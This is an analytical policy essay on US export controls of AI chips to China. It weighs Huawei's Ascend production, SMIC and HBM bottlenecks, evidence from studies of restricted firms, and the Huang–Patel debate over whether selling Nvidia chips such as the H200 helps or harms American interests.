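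The eventual claim doesn't imply the speed-up claim, because China might have built its own substitutes by the same date without controls, and controls on chip-making machines could even delay it. The speed-up claim doesn't imply the backfire claim either. If controls that began in 2022 led China to match American chips in 2033 instead of 2036, they would have denied it easy access to the best chips for eleven years and brought independence three years earlier. Without controls, China could have imported good chips during those three years, so it would gain mostly security of supply.

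### From a design to a working system

Engineers design chips with specialised software, most of it American. The United States began requiring licences to sell this software to China in May 2025, but dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Supply is a bigger problem for Huawei than design. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September the company moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up.

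A factory then prints the design onto silicon with light. The finest printing needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China has not been able to buy. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength about fourteen times longer. To get fine detail, it has to expose the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, which is half the density of the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

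Large chips are especially hard to make on an immature process. If defects fall at random, the share of dies (single pieces of silicon) without any defect is roughly

Y = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In an illustration by Epoch AI, 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips come out good. At the same defect rate, 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies would be good, but only 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre ones. This probably explains why Huawei built its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, from two dies of about 400 square millimetres, when the older 910C has two of about 665.

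SMIC's capacity is growing despite these difficulties. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and forecast that SMIC would no longer be Huawei's bottleneck.

The bottleneck moved to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. South Korean companies dominate the supply. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei has adapted by making two versions of the Ascend 950. One is for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic, so it uses slower memory. The other is for writing the answer and has HBM.

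The two main accounts of Chinese HBM disagree. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and its smaller rival XMC produce enough for about 240,000 Ascends in 2026. But *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying where it came from. CXMT had aimed to launch its HBM3 in the first half of the year but had not placed orders for mass production, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. CXMT may have supplied Huawei quietly, or the memory may have come from abroad.

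The next step is packaging, in which technicians mount the logic dies and the memory side by side on a base of very fine wiring. Chinese firms such as JCET have done this work for foreign customers for decades, and it is one of the country's strengths. Huawei needs that strength because it plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. The denser manufacturing process it will probably use for the 970 adds only about 20 percent more transistors per unit of area, so larger dies and bigger packages would have to supply most of the remaining factor of 3.3.

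Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is trying this first on phone chips, which are small and run cool, and expects the first Ascend chip to use it in 2030. Both dies in a stack have to work, so if 70 percent of phone dies are good, about half of two-die stacks would be good. For 800-square-millimetre dies, the share would be roughly 1 or 2 percent.

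Huawei comes closest to Nvidia in networking. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips with fast links, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and the company planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. Comparing chip counts overstates the larger system's capability, because any chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's larger system share connections that can become congested, so software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbours.

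That software, called CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. The speed-up claim is plausible here because Chinese laboratories that cannot buy all the Nvidia chips they want have to find and report bugs in Huawei's software that they would otherwise have little reason to look for.

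### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips, and that Huawei will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. It estimates that Huawei's 2026 chips could together do as much arithmetic as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, and Nvidia's 2026 chips as much as 23 million H100s.

The next table breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by the memory each chip uses. The unit figures come from Epoch AI. The last column combines Epoch AI's total with the speed of the Ascend 950, which is about half that of an H100.

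| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | About 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | About 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | About 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | About 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

By this estimate, chips with foreign memory supply more than 40 percent of the total performance. If CXMT and XMC delivered no usable HBM, the total would fall to about 760,000 H100 equivalents, unless Huawei found the memory elsewhere.

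The figures also imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, so the new Ascend 950 does less arithmetic than its predecessor. If every Ascend made in 2025 had been a 910C, that year's output would have equaled about 630,000 H100s, but the true figure is lower because some were an older, weaker model. Huawei nearly doubled the number of chips it made in 2026, but their total performance probably rose by less.

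Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but Cambricon, the best known of them, faces the same shortages of factory capacity and HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. If Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing performance that Chinese chip companies produce, as Epoch AI assumes, the whole Chinese industry will make about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, or 5 percent of Nvidia's output.

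Market share gives a very different impression. Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, said in the autumn that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Even if he is right, Huawei could have reached first place largely because American controls and Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia chips reduced Nvidia's sales.

### From 200,000 to "millions"

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). In April 2026, Jensen Huang spoke of "millions" in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Both figures are defensible only if they count different things.

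Analysts found that Huawei finished about four times as many Ascend chips in 2025 as Lutnick's figure. His figure is more plausible as a count of the chips Huawei could make without its stockpile of foreign parts. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million dies made by TSMC. Huawei used a shell company to get TSMC dies despite the controls. Epoch AI counts, from late 2024 to the end of 2025, about 610,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, and 300,000 older single-die chips. If a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, Huawei needed about 1.9 million dies for these chips, so the stockpile could have supplied them all.

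Huang's figure would be right if it is a running total. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, or 1.3 million over the two years. Another 1.5 million in 2026 would bring the total to 2.8 million, not counting Cambricon and others. "Millions" would also be right for dies, since 1.5 million Ascends with two dies each contain 3 million. News reports easily mix the two units. For example, RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* describes a plan for 2026 of 600,000 910Cs and "up to 1.6 million dies" across all models.

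Neither number measures how much compute China gets. The most useful figure for that is the 880,000 H100 equivalents, along with how many of them depend on memory that Huawei may not be able to get again.

### A policy older than the controls

In 2014, China's government adopted a national policy to build a world-leading semiconductor industry in all parts of the supply chain by 2030. The Congressional Research Service dates the American effort to tighten chip controls to 2018 and lists China's drive for self-sufficiency among the reasons for it. The controls therefore cannot have caused the original policy, which helped to bring them about.

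Chinese officials say they want "self-reliance" and a "secure and controllable" supply of chips. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other core technologies during the 2026–2030 five-year plan. On this view, the danger is that a foreign government can cut China off, and every new American restriction is evidence of that danger. Easing a restriction does little to reduce it, because the US government can reimpose the restriction later. In 2025 the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, then allowed them again within months.

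China also started funding its chip industry early. CXMT was founded in 2016, and SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM* attributes its rise partly to patient state capital. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, puts China's state funding for chips at well over $150 billion from 2014 through 2030. That is about three times the $52.7 billion in the American CHIPS Act of 2022.

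None of this refutes the claim that the controls sped China up, which is about its pace, not when it started. Steinfeld argues in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that the controls give the Chinese government and Chinese firms more reason to invest at home. There are signs of this. Spending on chip-making equipment rose by more than 53 percent in early 2025, even as overall investment in chips dipped, according to The Cipher Brief. That February, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, called that date "not credible" for the most advanced chips.

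But equipment spending can jump because companies stockpile machines before the next restriction, buying earlier but not more overall. The AI boom would also have drawn money into Chinese chips without any controls. *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, links the expansion of the country's memory makers to surging worldwide demand from AI. *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready* (Ang, 2026) found experts split on whether CXMT's rising share price reflects a temporary memory shortage or a lasting shift towards Chinese suppliers. Researchers need a comparison group to separate the effect of the controls from everything else.

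### Studies of restricted firms

The best comparison comes from a 2007 rule in which BIS restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods that could have military uses. BIS had proposed to cover 77 categories of physical products but removed 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the changes after 2007 in Chinese firms that had been importing the restricted products with those in firms that had imported only the products BIS removed.

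The restricted firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group, and their total imports of those goods fell by 55.4 percent. Their spending on research and development rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products filed 361 percent more patents related to those products.

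That last number represents only an extra 0.07 applications per firm per year, from a starting level of about 0.02. Liu and colleagues also had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, so a company that won customers after 2007 because it had innovated would be treated as if it had supplied them all along. The result for research spending lost statistical significance when they matched each restricted firm to one with a similar history, though the results for patents held. They do not know whether the patents led to lasting gains in productivity.

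Firms that the United States restricts by name seem to do much worse. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, followed 149 Chinese companies that BIS had put on its Entity List. Compared with similar unlisted companies, their revenue fell by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. Listing had no significant effect on solvency. This may be partly because the sample includes only firms that published accounts for at least three years after listing, which leaves out any that closed quickly.

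Researchers disagree about how listing affects firms' innovation. Albertson and colleagues cite several studies in which listed firms filed more patents. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper on 182 listed firms, found that they filed fewer patents and that the quality of those patents fell. Firms that had worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline. Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers count different kinds of patents. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents, while Liu and colleagues, in their study of the 2007 rule, also counted utility models, which usually protect smaller improvements.

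The evidence on suppliers is more consistent. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents in the fields that supply technology to the restricted ones, and a decline in the fields that use the restricted technology. Han, Jiang and Mei likewise found that sanctioned firms and their customers lost profits and innovated less, while firms further up the supply chain became more productive. A comparison of whole fields gives the speed-up claim less support. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that, in restricted fields, patent filings in China fell significantly only among American applicants, by 12 to 40 percent.

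Applied to AI chips, these results suggest that the controls hurt Huawei and its customers while giving SMIC, CXMT and Chinese toolmakers more business and more reason to innovate. This is evidence for part of the speed-up claim. But none of the studies measured when a country became able to replace a restricted product, and a firm that applies for a patent may still be far from mass-producing working chips. Probably few of the firms studied needed a machine as hard to replace as an EUV scanner.

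### The Sunway TaihuLight

Supporters of the speed-up claim often point to Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2013 using Intel processors. Its builder, the National University of Defense Technology, planned to upgrade it with more Intel chips. In February 2015 BIS put the university and three Chinese supercomputer centres on the Entity List, citing work related to nuclear weapons, and the US government refused Intel a licence for the upgrade.

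In June 2016, soon after Washington had refused China the best American processors, China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer with 40,960 processors of Chinese design. It reached 93 petaflops on the standard speed test, nearly three times Tianhe-2's 34, and took first place in the world ranking.

The dates don't fit the usual conclusion. Only sixteen months passed between the listing and the unveiling, too little time to design a new processor, manufacture tens of thousands and assemble them into a working machine. China had also built a smaller supercomputer, the Sunway BlueLight, with an earlier processor from the same family in 2011. The denial may have brought TaihuLight more money or attention, but the project was already well under way.

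The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is a better test, because that machine lost its Intel chips. Its engineers replaced them with a Chinese accelerator called the Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine appeared in the world ranking in 2018 at 61 petaflops, about two years later than planned. The denial led to a domestic substitute, but it also caused a delay.

TaihuLight shows that Chinese engineers could design a competitive processor for one demanding purpose, and that a government willing to pay could turn it into a leading machine. It did less well on a second test, meant to resemble work that moves a lot of data, where it reached 0.37 petaflops to Tianhe-2's 0.58. This was largely because its memory was slow, and Huawei has a similar weakness today.

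The TaihuLight case is weak evidence of whether China can supply a whole industry. Huawei makes as many Ascend chips in ten days as TaihuLight had processors, and it still falls far short of demand. TaihuLight's makers also used an older process that needed no EUV machine, before the United States began trying to keep advanced chip-making tools from China. In 2021 the United States put the centre that designed the processor on the Entity List as well.

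### Controls on chip-making equipment

The strongest reply to the claim that chip controls speed up Chinese substitution is that the United States also restricts chipmaking machines. A ban on chips sends Chinese customers to Chinese factories, but a ban on machines limits what those factories can make for them. Whether the two controls together speed up or delay substitution depends on which effect is stronger.

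The United States began trying to limit China's access to chipmaking machines in 2018, when officials pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC. In October 2022 BIS restricted a much wider range of tools, and Japan and the Netherlands followed with similar controls. BIS added equipment for advanced packaging in December 2024.

AI Frontiers argues that if EUV sales to China had not been blocked, SMIC would have received its first machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. With state support, it might have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. CXMT would also have had better tools for making HBM. Nobody can verify this, and a factory needs years to get good yields from an EUV machine. But later events fit the argument. Huawei would hardly have gone to the trouble and legal risk of getting dies from TSMC through a shell company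 if SMIC could have made them as well and as cheaply. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a process comparable to 5 nanometres by the end of the decade, because China's own EUV machines are unlikely to arrive before 2030.

The equipment controls have gaps, and Huawei has built its plans around them. Most tools for bonding stacked dies do not need an American licence. At Besi, a leading Dutch maker of such tools, China's share of sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that CXMT was not on the Entity List and could still buy American machines. Leaving CXMT off the list was a strange omission for a policy meant to slow substitution, because Huawei's main shortage is domestic HBM.

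Restricting chipmaking equipment also gives China a reason to build its own. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a bonding tool in March 2026. The claim that controls speed up Chinese development applies to equipment as well as chips, but the work gets harder further up the supply chain. Only one company has ever sold an EUV machine, while many can design a chip that does matrix multiplication.

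For the same reason, selling China more American chips would not necessarily slow Huawei down. Huawei already sells all the chips it can make, so in the short run an imported H200 would mostly add to China's compute rather than replace an Ascend. Later, imports could make investors less willing to fund new Chinese chip factories. That effect would be smaller if the state funded them anyway, as its record since 2014 suggests it would.

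### Weighing the speed-up against the years of denial

Forecasts of output allow a rough test of the backfire claim. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100 equivalents in 2028 and Huawei to produce about 1 million if it has only Chinese HBM. China accounted for 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. If China could buy 10 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 without controls, it would get about 10 million H100 equivalents. Even if the controls were responsible for every chip Huawei made that year, China would have lost about ten times as much compute as it gained.

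By 2030, Huawei could make more chips than China could have imported without the controls, but that alone wouldn't show that the controls backfired. In an optimistic case, China's memory makers expand fast enough for Huawei to produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year. If Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, the tenth of it that China could have imported would be about 10 million. Only the part of Huawei's output that the controls caused counts toward the backfire claim. If that were a third, the gain would be 4 to 6 million, still less than the loss. China would also have to make up for several years of earlier losses, and Nvidia's output is unlikely to stop growing, so the loss in 2030 would probably be larger.

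The backfire claim therefore looks false for this decade if we consider only compute. It could still be true later, or if the main harm to the United States is losing customers and influence. It would also look stronger if, without the controls, China could have bought far fewer Nvidia chips than assumed here, for example because American customers bought nearly all of them.

How much supply is adequate also depends on the threat. Even in the optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 would be about a seventh of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, which could satisfy an official who wants the United States to keep a large lead in total compute. But that output would be 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in one year, roughly as much AI compute as the whole world had when Stanford compiled its 2026 index. An official who fears a harm that needs a fixed amount of compute would have to assume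 that China could reach that amount with its own chips.

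## Losing the market to Chinese suppliers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks American officials are worried about the wrong outcome. In his April 2026 interview with Patel, he said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei chips first. He fears that developers will build AI on Chinese hardware, and that other countries will then buy that hardware because the best open-weight models run best on it. If he is right, refusing to sell chips to China helps cause the outcome he fears.

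In this definition of the threat, the actor is the Chinese chip industry, led by Huawei. The harm is the loss of customers and of influence over the software that the world's developers use. The amount that matters is market share, not compute. Huang expects the damage to show in a few years, when American companies try to sell to India, Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. The alternative without export controls is the vaguest part, because nobody knows what share Chinese suppliers would win if American companies could sell freely.

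### The case for selling

Huang said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025) that developers write more software for a kind of chip as more of those chips come into use, and that better software then increases chip sales. He wants Chinese developers to be part of this cycle because, he says, they make up half of the world's total. He has also said that 50 percent of AI researchers are Chinese, but noted that many of them work for American laboratories, so the share inside China may be lower.

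Officials in the second Trump administration took up the idea. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The stack is everything an AI application runs on, from the chips to the programming tools and models.

Two Washington think tanks also criticized overly strict chip controls. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* holds that chip companies need worldwide sales to pay for the next generation of products, and that a ban gives Chinese firms a market without American competition. ITIF would still keep chips from the Chinese military and restrict chipmaking machines, since it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans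 on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) recommends selling China highly capable chips but not the best ones.

The case for selling AI chips to China holds only if five things are true: the sales pay for research that American companies could not otherwise afford; developers find it hard to leave Nvidia's software; the sales take business from Chinese chipmakers; Chinese chips would probably spread abroad without those sales; and the United States is safer when a rival depends on its chips.

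### Whether Nvidia needs the money

ITIF wrote in spring 2025 that the American market alone was too small to support globally competitive technology companies. Nvidia had just taken a $5.5 billion loss on the H20, the weaker chip it had designed for China. Huang told Stratechery that the company had also given up $15 billion of sales.

Nvidia's revenue has since doubled, and little of the growth came from China. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) reports that the company had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103 percent more than a year earlier. Licensed sales of data-centre chips to China made up $2.4 billion, or 2.1 percent, of that revenue. Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter without any such sales, an increase about six times as large as the China sales it left out.

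Huang estimated the whole Chinese market at $50 billion a year, about 11 percent of Nvidia's revenue at the October rate. That would pay for a lot of research. But he also told Patel that demand for AI computing exceeds supply at any given moment, and a company that can already sell everything it makes earns little extra from one more customer. The argument that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to fund research was stronger in 2022, when China provided 21 percent of its revenue, and would become stronger again if American spending on data centres fell.

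Nvidia still does some legal business in China. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the controls, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

### Moving a model to another chip

Any chip with enough memory can hold a trained model's parameters, but the software that runs the model on the chip is difficult to move. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, lets developers write *kernels*, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers tune each kernel to a particular chip's memory and number formats. To move a model to a different kind of chip, they have to replace the kernels and the software that passes data between chips, then check that the model still gives the same answers at an acceptable speed.

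Huang thinks few developers will want to do this. Nvidia has several hundred million chips in use, so a program written in CUDA can run almost anywhere. Developers have also tested CUDA so thoroughly that when something fails, the mistake is probably in their own code.

Patel replied that American laboratories do not rely only on Nvidia's chips. He counted Claude and Gemini among the top three models, and both were arguably trained on Google's TPU chips. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Patel also said that 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from five cloud companies that had the resources to write their own kernels. Huang replied that moving models to other chips took a lot of work and that they did not run better there. Huang was more convincing about buyers in poorer countries and the Middle East, who may choose whichever chip runs a downloaded model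 well without changes.

Moving a model to a different kind of chip costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. If rewriting the software costs $100 million, that adds 1 percent to the bill of a company spending $10 billion on chips, but a start-up with $10 million of chips could not afford it. Large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the kind of customer that Washington approved for the H200, can therefore leave Nvidia most easily. But money does not make the switch quick, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train R2 on Huawei's chips. Running a finished model on a new chip is usually easier than training one on it.

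Huang's case for selling to China also depends on how hard it is to switch chips. If switching is easy, selling to China will not hold its developers, but Huang also has less to fear, because Nvidia can adapt a Chinese model built for Huawei, as Patel expected its engineers to do. If switching is hard, Huang has more reason to worry about models built for Huawei, but a ban also does more to slow Chinese laboratories, because they have to rebuild their software before they can use the chips they have.

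### Cars, phones and x86

Patel doubted that sales create lasting dependence. Tesla sold very good electric cars in China for years, and Apple sold very good phones, yet Chinese companies came to dominate both markets. Huang answered that drivers can change car brands easily, but computing platforms such as x86 and Arm are hard to replace.

The x86 architecture is the set of basic instructions that Intel and AMD processors carry out. It lasted because millions of people owned programs that ran only on those processors and that they could not rewrite. A large AI developer, by contrast, has its own source code and rewrites much of it for every new model. In 2020, Apple, which controlled all its own software, began moving its Macs from x86 to chips it had designed, and it finished in about three years.

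Phones are a better comparison than cars because, like AI chips, they depend on outside developers, and their history partly supports Huang. Chinese companies took most of their home market from Apple, but most of their phones still ran versions of Google's Android. Huawei moved its phones to its own operating system after the United States restricted its dealings with Google in 2019. Selling in China did not protect American hardware makers' share of the market, but American software lasted much longer, and the most determined effort to replace it followed a ban.

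### Whether Chinese chips would spread abroad

Huang's worst case requires Huawei to win customers outside China. Brookings thinks Huawei has an advantage there because it already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Future AI applications will run partly on such devices and partly in data centres, so a country that uses many Huawei devices has a reason to buy Huawei's data-centre chips too. Brookings gives no example of a buyer who chose chips this way, and it accepts that the advantage would matter mainly if America's best chips were only slightly better than Huawei's, or no better.

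Nvidia's chips are currently much better than Chinese ones, and Patel expected the gap to grow because China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Huang objected that manufacturing explains little of Nvidia's progress. He said that Nvidia's Blackwell generation performs 50 times as well as the older Hopper generation, although its transistors improved by only about 75 percent. He attributed the rest to the design of the chips, networks and software. If so, Huawei could also improve without better machines. But Nvidia's newest products would still be hard to beat in countries such as Brazil or Kenya, regardless of which older chips Nvidia was allowed to sell in China.

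Huawei also doesn't yet make enough chips to meet demand at home, so Chinese hardware is unlikely to take over foreign markets in the next few years. The threat is more plausible in the 2030s, so a sale today would help prevent it only if the sale still influenced developers then.

### What the United States gains from a dependent rival

Supporters of sales often treat China's dependence on American chips as a security benefit without explaining how it would work. The most obvious benefit is leverage, since Washington could threaten to cut off supply. But a cut-off would stop China from adding chips, and perhaps from getting repairs and updates, while the chips it had already bought would keep working. Nvidia has written software that can report which country some of its newer chips are in, but the company says it cannot use this software to switch them off.

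Leverage of this kind also shrinks when a government uses it. Chinese companies learned from the brief halt to H20 sales in 2025 how unreliable the supply was. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, warn that each new condition on a sale may shorten the period in which China depends on American suppliers. China also has leverage through the minerals it sells to American industry.

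As an example of a security loss, Huang told Patel that American policy had driven the country's telecommunications industry out of most of the world, "to the point where we don't control our own telecommunications anymore". That would be a serious harm, but it would come from American dependence on foreign suppliers, and American AI laboratories can buy American chips whether or not Chinese laboratories do.

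Dependence on American chips would not stop a Chinese model from attacking American networks. Huang himself said there was "no guarantee either way". The remaining benefits of keeping the market are influence in third countries and income from sales, but neither limits what China can do with a chip it has bought.

### What happened to the H200s

President Trump acted on the argument in December 2025. He announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would collect 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). BIS set the terms in January. Huang had also sought permission to sell a Blackwell chip, but the administration refused.

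Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under one million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The ratio is lower in computing speed than in number of chips. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, and Chinese industry is on course to produce about 1.1 million H100 equivalents this year. A million H200s would still have nearly doubled that supply.

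By May, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. American reluctance is not an obvious explanation, because three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

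The main obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. After Lutnick's remark about addiction in 2025, Chinese officials told developers not to buy the H20, and Phenomenal World reports that the internet regulator then banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. In 2026 officials let in some H200s case by case. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that officials told companies in July to put Chinese processors first for inference but allowed them to buy limited quantities of H200s for training. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the summer. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but that most of those had to stay outside the mainland. That largely meant Hong Kong, which lacks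 the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, including the H200, to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

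| Stage | Number of H200s | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Possible under the American rule | Just under 1 million (estimate) | February 2026 |
| Licensed by the United States | Ten companies, reportedly up to 100,000 each | May to August |
| Approved by Beijing | Possibly fewer than 200,000 in total | July |
| Delivered to the mainland | About 10,000 each for several large companies | By early November |
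| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November |
| Further shipments planned by Nvidia | None | 17 November |

The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which Reuters got from two unnamed people, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $15 billion, over six times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter to October. Kessler had said in July that hardly any had arrived. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stock as sold, or the sources included chips still on order. The number of chips that reached users is more certain and much smaller.

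### Whether the sales slowed China's own chips

Tang and Tran judged in February that the policy did not appear to be changing China's push to replace American hardware. They expected H200s to be a "temporary bridge", relieving the shortage while Chinese factories expanded. Nothing since has contradicted them. Huawei brought forward its next training chip in September and says it now outsells Nvidia in China.

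One of Beijing's reported conditions could lead American chip sales to help Chinese chipmakers. Tang and Tran describe a "70:30" rule that ties permission to import foreign chips to minimum purchases of Chinese ones. A company that wants 30,000 H200s would have to buy 70,000 Chinese chips if the 70 percent refers to Chinese chips, or about 13,000 if it refers to foreign ones. In either case, Chinese suppliers get orders, and the buyer has a reason to make its software work on both kinds of chip.

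The H200 episode is still a poor test of what large sales would do, because China never allowed them. A million H200s might have drawn developers and investors away from Huawei. But the episode does show that Chinese officials can prevent the dependence Lutnick wanted, and that they are willing to hold back their own AI companies to do so.

Demand, on the other hand, supports Huang's claim. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes Nvidia's share of the market before the summer shipments as nearly zero. That can only refer to legal sales of new AI chips, since smuggled and rented Nvidia chips make up a large part of the compute that Chinese companies use. Chinese developers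 have left CUDA much more slowly than Nvidia's official sales fell.

Beijing's division of the work also makes sense if switching from American to Chinese chips is hardest in training. Companies can use scarce American chips where Huawei's software is weakest, while demand for inference gives Chinese chipmakers steady orders and practice. An American policy of selling slightly older chips for all purposes does not counter this strategy well.

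### The same facts under two threats

When Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, its chairman, Tim Scott, said that the AI race "is not simply about market share", and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang wrote in his prepared testimony that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

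They need not disagree about any fact concerning chips. An official who fears losing the American lead in compute and one who fears losing the chip market can read the same evidence in opposite ways:

| Fact | If the threat is losing the lead | If the threat is losing the market |
|---|---|---|
| The H200 is better than the chips China can make in quantity | A reason to refuse it | A reason to sell it while customers still want it |
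| Beijing kept most H200s out | Good news, since China has less compute | Bad news, since Huawei has less competition |
| Chinese companies use smuggled and rented Nvidia chips | A failure of enforcement | A sign that developers still prefer American software |
| Huawei is improving | A reason to restrict chipmaking machines more tightly | A sign that the ban is backfiring |

When Patel said in April that any additional compute helps China, Huang asked him to accept that any additional sale helps the American technology industry. Both statements can be true, but to decide how many chips to allow companies to sell, an official has to judge how much additional danger is worth accepting for how much additional business.

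The two sides agree on more than the hearing suggested. Huang accepts in his testimony that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. ITIF supports the restrictions on chipmaking machines. They mainly disagree about whether to sell China older chips that are still better than its own.

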